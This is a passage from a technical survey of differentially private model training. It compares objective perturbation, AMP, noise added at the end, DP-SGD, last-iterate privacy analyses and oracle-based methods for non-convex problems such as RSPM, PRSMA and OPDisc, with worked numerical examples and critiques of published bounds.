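The step size is 1/0.26, u is 6, and σ is 5G = 10⁻⁵, so b has a standard deviation of 10. The threshold is 1,319 steps, and the example uses 1,500. After that many steps, the decaying terms are negligible (ρᴺᐟ² is about 10⁻¹³), and ε₀ is 0.02. At ε = 1, the formula gives a δ of about 5.2×10⁻⁸, including 1.5×10⁻⁸ from truncation.

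The threshold is simple to compute because it rounds several estimates upwards. A more precise version of the theorem keeps the original estimates and checks a proposed N directly. With it, we can certify ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷ from 519 steps, where δ(1) is 9.9×10⁻⁸, while 518 steps fall slightly short. This does not show that fewer steps are unsafe. In the hand-solved quadratic with equal curvature, any number of steps was enough.

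Weaker regularisation makes the run much longer. At λ = 0.001, with the other inputs set in the same way, the threshold rises from 1,319 to 16,148.

The accuracy bound for the example is also theoretical. With 99% probability over the sample, the expected regularised loss on new data is within 0.059 of the best possible. For scale, the all-zero model has a loss of about 0.69. Nearly all of the 0.059 comes from having a finite sample, and 0.0001 comes from the privacy noise.

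### Where the theorem does not apply

The proof that the map is one-to-one needs only strong convexity, smoothness and a Lipschitz Hessian (second derivatives that change at a limited rate). The privacy bound also needs a generalised linear model. Without that structure, a record can change the curvature in every direction, and even for exact minimisers the bound of Redberg and colleagues then multiplies the determinant term by d. The privacy bound therefore doesn't cover multinomial logistic regression, whose loss depends on one inner product per class.

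The Lipschitz condition excludes losses whose second derivative jumps, such as the Huber-type hinge loss, which joins a parabola to straight lines. Clipping the gradients, which Redberg and colleagues do so that AMP can handle squared loss, creates the same kind of jump. The smoothed hinge of Chaudhuri and colleagues satisfies the condition, but with M = 3/(2h²), which is 150 at h = 0.1.

The argument fails earlier if the model is constrained. Projection onto a ball sends many noise vectors to the same model on the boundary, so the map from noise to model is no longer one-to-one. The penalty must be (λ/2)‖w‖², which rules out the lasso.

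The guarantee holds only for the optimiser in the theorem, which uses all n records and the same η at every step. The theorem does not cover mini-batches, momentum, line searches or a data-dependent stopping rule. It also does not cover L-BFGS, whose step directions depend on earlier gradients in a way that the Jacobian recursion does not describe. Replacing the loop with a call to SciPy therefore loses the guarantee, even if the result is closer to the minimum.

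The gradient steps can start from any fixed public point w₀, such as a model trained on public data. The threshold then uses R + ‖w₀‖ in place of R. The theorem does not cover a starting point that depends on z or on the private records.

The program may release only the last iterate, w_N. The first iterate is w₁ = −η(∇J(0) + z), so anyone who sees it can compute ∇J(0) + z. At the end of the run, ∇J(w_N) + z is almost zero. Someone with both w₁ and w_N can therefore calculate ∇J(0) − ∇J(w_N) almost exactly, free of the noise z. Saved checkpoints and training logs need the same protection as the data. Methods that add fresh noise at every step can be less vulnerable to this problem.

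Finally, the theorem assumes exact arithmetic. After 1,500 steps in the example, the bound on the leftover gradient is about 3×10⁻²⁶ times its initial size, far below double-precision rounding error. In a real program, the last several hundred steps would make little or no difference to the output, and the smooth map in the proof would be a function between finite sets of numbers.

### Cost and noise compared with AMP

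Applying the fixed-step theorem to the worked example for AMP, with 20 parameters and u = 7, gives:

| | AMP | Fixed number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of b | 15.8 | 11 |
| Noise added to the solver's result | 0.029 | None |
| Solver | Any that reaches γ = 10⁻⁸ | Gradient descent with constant η |
| Gradient steps that suffice for every dataset | About 8,300 | About 27,500, or 13,000 with the precise version |

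The smaller b comes mostly from tighter privacy accounting. AMP gives its second noise only 1% of the privacy budget, so removing that noise frees very little. AMP's formula for the first noise is looser, but AMP could replace it with the exact-minimiser limit of the new theorem.

The fixed-step method gains modestly from not needing a second noise. In a direction where the curvature is 0.1, its only noise shifts the model by about 0.011, so the 0.029 added by AMP's second noise would be larger. But AMP can shrink that second noise with little extra computation by tightening γ.

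AMP has the advantage in speed because the trainer can choose a faster solver. Redberg and colleagues chose L-BFGS for their experiments because it uses curvature to get closer to the minimum. The fixed-step theorem requires a number of full passes proportional to β/λ, up to a logarithmic factor. If λ shrinks like 1/√n, as one of the paper's calibrations suggests, training takes on the order of n^(3/2) log n single-record gradients. In *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, solvers that process single records, followed by output noise, need about n log n gradients.

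The fixed-step program takes more computation but is simpler to run and audit. It has no tolerance to meet, so it cannot fail on one dataset and succeed on its neighbour, and its learning rate, 1/β, follows from public constants and needs no tuning. For a strongly regularised logistic regression, where about a thousand passes over the data are feasible, that simplicity may justify the extra computation. AMP is more practical when regularisation is weak or the trainer wants to keep an existing L-BFGS solver.

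## Methods whose guarantee covers the iterations themselves

A privacy proof can compare two runs of the same optimiser on neighbouring datasets and bound how much their results can differ after the steps the program actually took. The program adds noise either to the last iterate or at every step. The resulting privacy guarantee holds whether or not the run has converged, so the trainer needs no tolerance or convergence test.

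### Noise after a fixed number of gradient steps

Run gradient descent on the objectives J and J′ of two neighbouring datasets, from the same starting point and with the same step size η of at most 1/β. Call the iterates wₖ and vₖ. After one more step, their difference is

wₖ₊₁ − vₖ₊₁ = [wₖ − η∇J(wₖ)] − [vₖ − η∇J(vₖ)] + η[∇J′(vₖ) − ∇J(vₖ)].

The first two brackets apply the same gradient step to two different points. Strong convexity and smoothness shrink the distance between those points to at most ρ = 1 − ηλ times its previous value. The last bracket contains only the effect of the replaced record and has length at most 2L/n. The distance dₖ between the runs therefore satisfies dₖ₊₁ ≤ ρdₖ + 2ηL/n. Since d₀ = 0, adding up the geometric series gives

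dₖ ≤ (2L/(nλ))(1 − ρᵏ).

This is always below 2L/(nλ), the sensitivity bound for the exact minimiser, so a stopped iterate needs no more noise than the minimiser would. Watkins and Arora prove the same bound for two runs that share a noise vector, and setting that vector to zero gives the result for plain gradient descent. With n = 10,000, L = 1 and η = 1/β, the sensitivity is:

| Steps | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.0001 |
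|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.0080 |
| 100 | 0.0196 | 0.078 |
| 1,000 | 0.0200 | 0.66 |
| Exact minimiser | 0.0200 | 2.00 |

At λ = 0.01 the gain over a strict gradient tolerance, which required noise for a sensitivity of 0.0202, is negligible. Zhang and colleagues' bound for a similar fixed run was 0.052. At λ = 0.0001 the gain can be large. Certifying closeness to the minimum took about 34,500 steps and required noise for a sensitivity of 2.02, while stopping after 100 steps requires about 4% of that noise. The model is then still far from the minimum in the flattest directions, but it may predict just as well. With no penalty, the bound becomes 2ηLk/n, which grows with every step.

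Projecting each iterate onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points, so the bound also covers constrained problems. The solver has to start from the same point on both datasets. That point can be a public model, or a model released by an earlier private procedure if the trainer adds up the two guarantees. Momentum and L-BFGS need their own analysis because their steps do not shrink distances in this simple way.

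### Why the data must not choose the number of steps

The bound compares the two runs after the same number of steps. One example is a model with one parameter, the linear loss −yw, λ = 0.01 and 10,000 labels that average 0.5. The minimum is at 50, and gradient descent from zero with η = 1/0.26 reaches 16.2 after ten steps. Flipping one label moves the tenth iterate by 0.0065, the distance the noise has to hide. If only one run took an eleventh step, its model would move by another 1.3.

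A stopping rule can turn the small difference into the large one. After ten steps, the gradients for the two datasets have sizes 0.33778 and 0.33792. If the program stops when the gradient size falls below a threshold between these values, it stops after ten steps on one dataset and continues on the other. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise for a sensitivity of 0.0065 has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the two results are about 25 standard deviations apart. A line search causes a similar problem because its step size depends on the data.

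A trainer who wants a data-dependent stop has to fall back on the gradient tolerance and its larger sensitivity.

### Stochastic gradient descent with noise at the end

In *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2016) extended the argument from full gradient descent, which reads the whole dataset at each step, to stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each record. Their method shuffles the records and makes k passes through them. Two neighbouring runs with the same shuffled order differ only in the step that uses the replaced record, which occurs once per pass. That step adds at most 2ηL to the distance between their models. The other steps never increase the distance if each record's loss is convex and β-smooth, and they shrink it if the losses are also strongly convex.

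| Each record's loss | Step size | Sensitivity after k passes |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Constant η ≤ 2/β | 2kLη |
| λ-strongly convex | Constant η ≤ 1/β | 2ηL/(1 − (1 − ηλ)ⁿ) |
| λ-strongly convex | Smaller of 1/β and 1/(λt) at step t | 2L/(nλ) |

The last row follows from a cancellation. Meeting the replaced record at step t adds at most 2L/(λt) to the distance. Every later step s multiplies the distance by 1 − 1/s, and the product of these factors up to the final step, kn, is t/(kn). The record thus contributes 2L/(λkn) in each pass, wherever it stands in the order, and 2L/(nλ) over k passes. (The cap of 1/β on the early steps does not change the total.)

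In the running example with λ = 0.01, the decreasing step size gives a sensitivity of 0.02 for any number of passes. A constant step of 0.01 gives 0.032. Without a penalty, the same constant step gives 0.02 per pass, or 0.2 after ten passes. Large constant steps make the sensitivity far too high. At η = 1/0.26 it is 7.7, because the last record in the order moves the model by a full step, and no later update shrinks that change.

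These bounds hold for every shuffled order, so they avoid the weakness of solver guarantees that hold only on average. The program must choose the order without looking at the data, but it may reshuffle before each pass. With a constant step size, it may also release an average of the iterates, because the sensitivity in the table then holds for every iterate. With the decreasing step size, an average needs more noise because earlier iterates are more sensitive than the last one, although Wu and colleagues state that averaging does not affect their bounds. For the linear loss with steps of 1/(λt), replacing the first record can move the iterate after step t by 2L/(λt). Averaged over one pass through 10,000 records, this movement is almost ten times the sensitivity of the final model.

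The paper includes the penalty in each record's loss, so its L is 1 + λR for models of norm at most R. The experiments set R = 1/λ, so L = 2. However, L = 1 is enough for logistic regression because the penalty cancels, as it does in the bound of Lowy and Razaviyayn.

A more serious problem is that Wu and colleagues claim batching divides all their sensitivity bounds by the batch size b, which is false for the decreasing step size. Averaging the gradients of b records in each step reduces the replaced record's effect on that step to 1/b of what it was, and with a constant step size η and no strong convexity the sensitivity falls to 2kLη/b. But a pass has only n/b steps, so a decreasing step size shrinks less over the pass, which exactly offsets the benefit of averaging. The linear loss is a counterexample: one pass with steps of 1/(λt) ends at the exact minimiser for every batch size, and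 replacing a record can move that minimiser by the full 2/(nλ).

The experiments used batches of 50 and divided the sensitivity by 50. If t counted batches, as in the published update rule, the strongly convex runs had about 1/25 of the noise that the corrected bound requires. The shortfall would be a factor of 50, but the inflated L offsets a factor of two. Under pure differential privacy, a run with a stated ε of 0.1 could then be proved private only at ε = 2.5.

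The convex results do not have this problem. On the MNIST handwritten digits, with ε = 4 and one record per step, accuracy fell from 71% after one pass to 45% after 20, as the growing noise outweighed the better fit. With batches of ten, accuracy after 20 passes was back at 71%. The paper reports up to four times the accuracy of two older methods that add noise at every step, but part of that comparison depends on the batch error, and the noise in the older methods was set using looser privacy accounting than trainers use now.

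The practical advantage of adding noise at the end is better established. Wu and colleagues added their method to Bismarck, a system that trains models inside a database, with about ten lines of Python. The older methods required changes to the update code and took two to three times as long with batches of ten and up to six times as long with single records, mostly because of the time spent drawing noise.

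The paper's advice to run until the training error stops falling quickly is unsafe. The advice relies on the strongly convex sensitivity not depending on the number of passes, k, but the proofs compare only runs of equal length, and changing one record could change when training stops. With steps of 1/(λt), a sixth pass can move the model by up to about 0.18 L/λ, which for 10,000 records is roughly 900 times the sensitivity. A nearly converged model would move much less, but the proof does not guarantee this. The trainer should therefore fix k in advance.

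### Noise at every step

DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), puts the noise inside the loop. Each step works as follows:

1. Include each record in the batch independently with probability q.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each record in the batch, and shorten any gradient longer than C to length C.
3. Add up the shortened gradients, add normal noise with standard deviation σC in each coordinate, and divide by the expected batch size, qn.
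4. Move the model against this noisy average.

Adding or removing a record changes the sum by at most C, so each step is a Gaussian mechanism with noise level σ relative to the sensitivity. The random batches strengthen the guarantee because any given record is usually absent from the batch. An accounting program computes the privacy loss of one step and composes it over all the steps. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) explains that numerical integration makes the calculation for one step almost exact.

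Better accounting has greatly reduced the calculated ε. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the 2016 paper calculated ε = 1.26 for 100 passes over the data, where the older composition theorem gave 9.34. For 400 passes, the figures were 2.55 and 24.22. Taking four times as many steps therefore roughly doubled ε under the new method, in line with the usual square-root growth.

The proof does not require convexity or smoothness, because clipping alone limits each record's influence. It therefore applies to neural networks as well as logistic regression. It also applies to every intermediate model, so a trainer may publish checkpoints or use the noisy models to decide when to stop, as long as the privacy budget covers the largest number of steps the program could have taken.

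However, the guarantee depends on how the program draws each batch and what it divides by. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) notes that the original algorithm divides by the expected batch size. That number is a public constant, while the actual size depends on which records the program drew. A program that divides by the actual size, or fills its batches by shuffling, runs a different procedure and needs an analysis of that procedure.

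Newer methods add noise that is correlated between steps, so later noise partly cancels earlier noise. If the rows of a matrix G are the summed gradients, the program uses G + C⁻¹Z, where Z is independent normal noise and the matrix C sets the correlation. (This C is unrelated to the clipping length.) Multiplying by C gives CG + Z, which is an ordinary Gaussian mechanism, and both forms have the same guarantee by post-processing. DP-SGD is the case in which C is the identity. The proof again covers the whole sequence of noisy gradients and does not assume that training reaches a minimum.

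### Paying only for the last model

Composition counts the privacy loss from every noisy gradient, even if the trainer publishes only the final model. For the linear loss with a penalty, suppose full-batch gradient descent adds fresh normal noise of standard deviation σ to the average gradient at every step, and replacing a record changes that gradient by at most G = 2L/n. Publishing all K noisy gradients then has the same privacy loss as a single Gaussian mechanism with the same noise and sensitivity √K · G.

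The last iterate alone is normally distributed. Replacing a record shifts its mean by at most (G/λ)(1 − ρᴷ), and its variance is η²σ²(1 − ρ²ᴷ)/(1 − ρ²). Dividing the squared shift by the variance shows that publishing it costs as much as publishing

((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) · ((1 − ρᴷ)/(1 + ρᴷ))

noisy gradients. With λ = 0.01 and η = 1/0.26, this number never exceeds 51, however long the run. For σ = 50G and δ = 10⁻⁶, the exact Gaussian condition gives:

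| Steps | ε if every step is public | ε if only the last model is public |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 0.58 |

The penalty pulls the two runs together at every step, so earlier differences between them shrink while each step adds new noise. Bok, Su and Altschuler proved an exact bound of this kind for strongly convex losses in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* (2024). Their analysis also covers cyclic and random batches, with or without constraints.

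For the linear loss, a long noisy run leaves as much noise in the model as output perturbation does, about 0.14 at ε = 0.58. The noisy run does better where the data add curvature, because the gradient steps shrink the noise there. In a direction with curvature 0.1, its noise falls to about 0.05, while output perturbation still adds 0.14.

### How the last-iterate proofs developed

Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, gave the first such analysis, for one pass of noisy stochastic gradient descent. The losses have to be convex, L-Lipschitz and β-smooth, and the step size at most 2/β. If the replaced record comes at position t, it moves the model by at most 2ηL, and n − t + 1 noise draws remain to hide that movement. The proof spreads the movement evenly over them. Each draw then has to hide only a small shift, and because the cost of a shift grows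 with its square, the total Rényi cost at order α is

2αL²/(σ²(n − t + 1)).

The record used first therefore loses 1/n as much privacy as the one used last. The order of the records need not be random or secret, unlike in DP-SGD. To protect everyone about equally, the program can stop after a random number of steps or use public records for the final steps. The argument also applies to other optimisers whose steps never increase the distance between two points. *From Noisy Fixed-Point Iterations to Private ADMM for Centralized and Federated Learning* (2023) extends it to ADMM, a method that splits a problem into smaller parts and solves them in turn.

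Over many passes, the 2018 bound still grows with the number of steps. Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, proved a bound that levels off for full-batch noisy gradient descent on smooth, strongly convex losses. They treat the discrete steps as snapshots of a continuous random process, in which the privacy loss grows more slowly as it accumulates. For curvature 1 and step size η, the bound after K steps is proportional to 1 − e^(−ηK/2), and it is tight up to constants. If the losses are also Lipschitz, the method reaches the best possible order of training loss, d/(n²ε²), with about n log n single-record gradients.

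Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, removed the need for strong convexity by keeping the model in a convex set of diameter D. Up to a constant factor, and for a wide range of settings, the Rényi cost after T steps is

(αL²/(n²σ²)) · min{T, nD/(Lη)}.

The proof only has to cover the last T̄ steps, because the two runs are at most D apart when those steps begin, whatever happened earlier. Composition over these steps adds a privacy loss proportional to T̄, and hiding the initial distance D adds one proportional to 1/T̄. The two balance at about nD/(Lη) steps. With n = 10,000, D = 2 and L = η = 1, the privacy loss stops growing after roughly 20,000 steps. A matching lower bound shows that the limit cannot be much smaller.

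The result holds only if the step size does not shrink. If the step size falls as t⁻ᶜ, the privacy loss keeps growing, though more slowly than under composition. Strong convexity removes the need for a bounded set and reduces the threshold to about 1/(ηλ) steps, up to logarithmic factors.

Later work weakened the conditions on the loss. *Mixing Times and Privacy Analysis for the Projected Langevin Algorithm* (2025) covers convex Lipschitz losses that are only weakly smooth. Chien and Li also dropped convexity in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (2024). They assume a bounded set and a Hölder-continuous gradient, meaning it changes by at most a constant times some power of the distance moved.

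No theorem can show that hiding the intermediate models improves privacy for every loss. *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a non-convex loss for which the last model reveals as much as all the intermediate models together. Anyone training a neural network should therefore use the privacy bound from composition over all iterations, unless the network and its settings meet the conditions of a theorem that gives a tighter one.

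Every last-iterate guarantee depends on keeping the intermediate models secret. Releasing checkpoints, gradient logs or a preview model breaks it. Feldman and colleagues note that this rules out standard federated learning, in which participants receive the current model after each update. The number of steps also has to be fixed, because a stopping time that depends on hidden iterates can leak information about them.

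### A method that reads the data once

Feldman, Koren and Talwar showed in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) that a private method can reach the best possible loss on new data, up to constants, with at most about n single-record gradients. One of their algorithms runs stochastic gradient descent in phases, with smaller steps in later phases. Each phase uses its own set of records, and the algorithm adds noise to the result before starting the next phase from it. For one pass over convex, smooth losses, the sensitivity is 2Lη, as in the bolt-on method, so smaller steps need less noise. Since each record directly affects only one phase, each phase can use the whole privacy budget.

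For strongly convex losses, the paper's algorithm runs a method of this kind about log log n times, doubling the number of records each round. With base-2 logarithms and n = 10,000, there are four rounds of about 380, 750, 1,500 and 3,000 records. The running time is linear only if the losses are smooth and the condition number β/λ is at most on the order of √(n/log n), or √d divided by the privacy parameter if that is larger. Here √(n/log n) is about 27. The running example has a condition number of 26 at λ = 0.01, which is close to the limit if the hidden constant is near one, and 2,501 at λ = 0.0001. Without smoothness, the algorithm needs on the order of n² gradients.

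### What each method costs

For a regularised logistic regression on 10,000 records, the main costs compare as follows:

| Method | Single-record gradients | Noise | Intermediate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 full gradient steps, noise at the end | 1 million | Sensitivity at most 0.0196 at λ = 0.01 | Secret |
| Ten passes of bolt-on SGD, decreasing steps | 100,000 | Sensitivity 0.02 at λ = 0.01 | Secret |
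| DP-SGD with full composition | Steps × average batch size | ε grows roughly with the square root of the steps | May be public |
| Noisy gradient descent, last iterate only | 10,000 per step | ε levels off | Secret |
| Phased SGD | At most about 10,000 | Added after each phase | Public after each phase's noise |

Gradient counts alone are not enough to choose a method. Ten passes of bolt-on SGD may leave the model further from the minimum than 100 full steps would. The linear-time result gives only the order of the error, so on a dataset this small its constants could matter more than the saved computation.

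Tuning can reduce accuracy by more than the difference between two methods. Full gradient descent can take its step size from public constants, which leaves only the number of steps to choose. DP-SGD needs a learning rate, a clipping length, a batch size and a number of steps. The earlier comparison with AMP showed how much searching for the learning rate alone can reduce accuracy at small ε. Tuning can also reduce the accuracy of methods that add noise at the end.

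Wu and colleagues tuned privately by splitting the records into seven parts. They trained six models, one for each combination of two pass counts and three values of λ, each on a different part. They then tested the models on the seventh part and picked one at random, with higher probabilities for models that made fewer errors. This adds little to ε, but each model learns from far fewer records. Tuning on public data from a similar population avoids both the increase in ε and the loss of training records.

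The guarantees for methods that add noise at the end or count only the last iterate hold only for a particular update rule, as does the fixed-step theorem for objective perturbation. With full composition, DP-SGD allows any update computed from the noisy gradients alone, because such an update is post-processing. A trainer can therefore add momentum or adaptive step sizes after the noise without changing ε. For a convex model with a moderate penalty, a fixed run of gradient descent followed by noise is the simplest of these methods to implement correctly. DP-SGD is safer when the loss is not convex or other people will see the intermediate models.

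## Problems whose minimum cannot be certified

The distance bounds for inexact solvers rely on convexity. In a strongly convex problem, a small gradient guarantees that the solver's output is close to the only minimiser, and replacing one record cannot move that minimiser far. Many useful objectives are not convex, such as the number of misclassified records or the loss of a neural network. A solver can then stop at a point with zero gradient that is far from the best model, and replacing a single record can make a very different model the best one.

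### Two minima of nearly equal depth

Suppose each of 10,000 records is a number y between −1 and 1, with average ȳ, and training minimises

J(w) = (w² − 1)² + ȳw.

The first term has two equally deep valleys, at −1 and +1, with a peak at 0. The second term tilts the curve slightly. If ȳ = 0.0001, the left valley is deeper by 0.0002. Replacing one record of 1 with −1 changes ȳ to −0.0001 and makes the right valley deeper, so the exact minimiser jumps from about −1 to about +1.

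The curvature at the bottom of each valley is 8, so the convex formula 2L/(nλ) with L = 1 and λ = 8 gives 0.000025, which is about how far each bottom shifts. The true sensitivity is about 2, roughly 80,000 times as large, and collecting more records does not reduce it.

The stopping tests also fail. With ȳ = 0.0001, the gradient is zero at the bottom of the right valley, which is 2 away from the minimiser. At w = 0 the gradient is 0.0001, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ accepts a point almost at the top of the peak. With several parameters, a small gradient can also occur near a saddle point, which is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others. An objective gap of 0.0002 doesn't show which valley the solver is in either.

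Fixing the number of gradient steps does not help by itself. Gradient descent started at 0 goes left on one dataset and right on the other. Near the peak the curvature is −4, so each step of size η multiplies the distance between the two runs by about 1 + 4η. Starting at 0.5 would send every run to the right-hand valley, but proving this takes detailed knowledge of the objective.

One way around this problem is to add noise to the objective. If we add zw to J, where z is normal with standard deviation 0.001, the left valley is deeper with probability 54% on the first dataset and 46% on its neighbour. The two possible models are still far apart, but each has a similar probability on both datasets. A proof based on this similarity needs no distance bound, though in general it needs a solver that finds the deeper valley.

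### Guarantees that depend on the solver

In *How to Use Heuristics for Differential Privacy*, Neel, Roth and Wu (2018) studied algorithms that call an oracle, an idealised solver that always returns an exact global minimiser, and what happens when the actual solver is unreliable. They call a guarantee contingent if its proof assumes that the oracle is right. A robust guarantee holds whatever program replaces the oracle, even one controlled by an adversary. They accept contingent accuracy theorems because a trainer can measure accuracy on data. Privacy is a claim about every possible dataset, so good results on a few datasets cannot establish it.

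Some practical solvers can prove that a solution is optimal. An integer-programming solver that uses branch and bound keeps the best solution found so far and a lower bound on the value any other solution could achieve. When the best solution's value equals that bound, the solution is optimal. Neel and colleagues call a solver certifiable if it may stop without an answer but never returns a wrong one. Other methods, such as logistic regression, can fail without any indication. When logistic regression is used to look for the linear classifier with the fewest errors, it minimises a convex substitute for the error count and does not show whether another classifier would make fewer errors.

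In practice, solvers usually certify a minimum only to within a tolerance. Prastakos, Behdin and Mazumder (2025), in *Differentially Private High-dimensional Variable Selection via Integer Programming*, privately choose a few predictive features out of as many as 10,000. Their main method finds the R best feature sets, gives every other set the score of the R-th, and samples a set using these scores. The privacy theorem assumes that the sets found are exactly the R best, but the solver in the experiments stops when its bounds agree to within 0.5%. It could rank two sets that close together in the wrong order, so the theorem does not cover the reported runs.

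### An algorithm that trusts the oracle

The first algorithm in the 2018 paper, Report Separator-Perturbed Min (RSPM), chooses from a finite set of classifiers. It needs a separator set, a list of m invented records such that any two classifiers disagree on at least one of them. For rules that answer yes when certain features are all present, d records are enough. Each record lacks one of the d features, and a rule answers no on it exactly when the rule requires that feature. RSPM then takes three steps:

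1. Draw a weight for each invented record from the Laplace distribution with scale m/ε, whose density is proportional to exp(−ε|x|/m).
2. Add the invented records to the data with these weights. Real records have weight 1.
3. Ask the oracle for the classifier with the smallest weighted number of errors, and release it.

For the proof, suppose classifier q wins on dataset D. We lower by 1 the weight of every invented record that q gets wrong, and raise by 1 the weight of every one it gets right. q then gains at least 1 on every rival, because any rival disagrees with q on at least one invented record. The shift changes the density of the weights by a factor of at most e^ε.

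A gain of 1 does not always ensure that q also wins on the neighbouring dataset, contrary to the published proof. Replacing a record can reduce q's lead over a rival by as much as 2, which happens when q is right on the old record and wrong on the new one while the rival is the opposite. For example, suppose two classifiers disagree on every record and there is only one invented record. If the first makes t more errors than the second, with t ≥ 0, it wins with probability e^(−εt)/2. One replacement can raise t by 2, which divides this probability by e^(2ε), so RSPM as published is only 2ε-differentially private in this case. Doubling the scale of the noise restores the stated guarantee.

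With probability 95%, the published version's error rate is within 2m² ln(20m)/(εn) of the best possible. For m = 10, ε = 1 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.11, or 0.21 with the doubled noise. The exponential mechanism, which scores every classifier and is more likely to choose those with low error, has an excess error of order m/(εn), but it may have to score 2ᵐ classifiers.

The privacy proof also fails if the oracle ever returns a solution that isn't the exact minimiser, because shifting the weights only ensures that q is the minimiser on the neighbouring dataset, not that the oracle will return it.

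### Why retrying leaks

A certifiable solver makes failed runs detectable, but redrawing the noise and retrying until an answer is certified can leak whether a person's record was used, even though every released answer is an exact minimiser. Suppose classifier A is the exact minimiser in about 30% of noise draws, with or without Alice's record. With her record, the solver certifies every answer. Without it, the solver times out whenever A is the minimiser. The retrying program then releases A about 30% of the time with Alice's record and never without it, so δ must be at least about 0.3.

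Checking beforehand that failures are rare does not solve the problem, because the result of the check can itself reveal information about the data. The failure rate can be close to zero on one dataset and close to one on a neighbouring dataset.

The 2018 paper's solution is the Private Robust Subsampling Meta-Algorithm (PRSMA). For a final guarantee of (ε, δ), it uses ε* = ε/62 and δ* = δ/11 internally:

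1. Split the records at random into K = (1 + ln(2/δ*))/ε* equal parts.
2. Run the private algorithm ln(K/δ*)/δ* times on each part, with the privacy parameter ε′ = 1/√(8(n/K) ln(2K/δ*)). If even one run lacks a certificate, mark the part as failed.
3. Count the parts that passed and add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε*. Unless the result exceeds (1 + ln(1/δ*))/ε*, report failure and stop.
4. Pick a passing part at random and release one of its answers.

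Each record belongs to only one part, so it changes the count by at most 1, and the noise hides that change. It is harder to show that the released answer does not reveal which parts passed. The parameter ε′ is so small that, with high probability, any two parts produce a given set of answers with probabilities within a factor of e² of each other, even though the parts share no records. At least 1/ε* parts have normally passed by step 4, so adding or removing one changes the probability of any result by a fraction of order ε*.

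PRSMA greatly increases the computation and data required. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, it splits the data into about 1,110 parts and calls the solver 256 million times on each, for a total of roughly 280 billion calls. A dataset of 10,000 records would leave nine records per part. The excess error also shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√(εn) instead of 1/(εn). With m = 10, the error bound for RSPM reaches 0.1 at about 10,600 records, while the bound for RSPM inside PRSMA reaches it at about 24 trillion.

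The printed constants also cause unnecessary failures. Even if every part passes, the count exceeds the threshold by only ln(2)/ε*, and the noise cancels that margin a quarter of the time. The accuracy theorem allows failure with probability at most δ*. Using about twice as many parts would fix the problem.

PRSMA is best read as a proof that a robust guarantee is possible. Block, Bun and colleagues (2024), in *Oracle-Efficient Differentially Private Learning with Public Data*, extend the RSPM approach by replacing the separator set with public unlabelled records. They say PRSMA can make the pure (δ = 0) versions of their methods robust "at a minimal cost on accuracy", but this claim is hard to reconcile with these figures.

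### Objective perturbation without convexity

Few model classes are known to have a small separator set. *Oracle Efficient Private Non-Convex Optimization* (Neel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) avoids the need for one by adding noise directly to the objective. Its discrete algorithm, OPDisc, chooses from models of length at most R that are at least s apart. Each record's loss must be L-Lipschitz on these models but need not be convex or smooth. Counting errors meets this condition with L = 1/s.

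An ordinary linear noise term does not work here. The proof has to change the noise slightly so that the winner ŵ on one dataset also wins on the other. Tilting the objective in the direction of ŵ helps ŵ, but it helps 2ŵ even more. OPDisc therefore gives each model an extra coordinate that brings them all to the same length:

π(w) = (w, √(R² − ‖w‖²))/R.

It then minimises the summed loss minus η·π(w), where η is a normal vector with d + 1 coordinates and standard deviation

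σ = 7LR² √(ln(1/δ))/(sε).

Every π(w) has length 1, so adding cπ(ŵ) to the noise improves ŵ against a rival v by

(c/2)‖π(ŵ) − π(v)‖² ≥ c‖ŵ − v‖²/(2R²).

Replacing a record increases the loss of ŵ relative to that of v by at most 2L‖ŵ − v‖. Because the models are at least s apart, c = 4LR²/s is enough. Without a minimum spacing, no finite c would be enough.

The proof has a gap that the choice of σ does not close. It shows that, for one fixed model, the shift changes the noise density by a factor of at most e^ε with probability 1 − δ. But the selected model depends on the noise, and minimising the objective tends to select models whose π(w) points along η, which is where the density changes most. Redberg and colleagues found the same kind of gap in the 2012 proof of objective perturbation. A bound that uses the full length of η fixes the problem, but the privacy loss it gives grows with √d.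 For the 23 features in the paper's experiments, a stated ε of 1 becomes about 1.45 at the same δ.

The continuous algorithm, OPSamp, accepts a solver that comes within α of the global minimum. The algorithm solves many copies of the problem, each with new noise in the objective, then averages the solutions and adds Laplace noise to the average. The privacy proof assumes a Lipschitz loss but doesn't assume convexity. Without convexity, however, the averaged model can be inaccurate. In the two-valley example, averaging solutions near −1 and +1 can give a model near 0, the worst point between them.

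The noise scale in the 2019 version of the paper by Neel, Roth and colleagues needs two corrections. Its term for the random error of the average relies on a bound that holds for each parameter separately, but the error summed over all d parameters can be d times as large. Its term for the solver's error, α/(10L), should be n times as large, because it comes from a result about the summed loss, while the paper defines α for the average loss. With ten parameters and δ = 10⁻⁶, the method also needs about 8.4 million solves to keep the random error of each parameter's average within 0.1% of the allowed range.

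The experiments tested only OPDisc and RSPM, on 15,682 records from the Adult census dataset. The task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The integer-programming solver Gurobi minimised the number of errors directly, and the baseline was logistic regression trained with DP-SGD. Neel and colleagues report that both methods were much more accurate than the baseline, and that OPDisc performed best and most consistently. The comparison somewhat favoured the baseline, because they chose the features and training settings that gave it the highest accuracy and did not count that search against its privacy budget.

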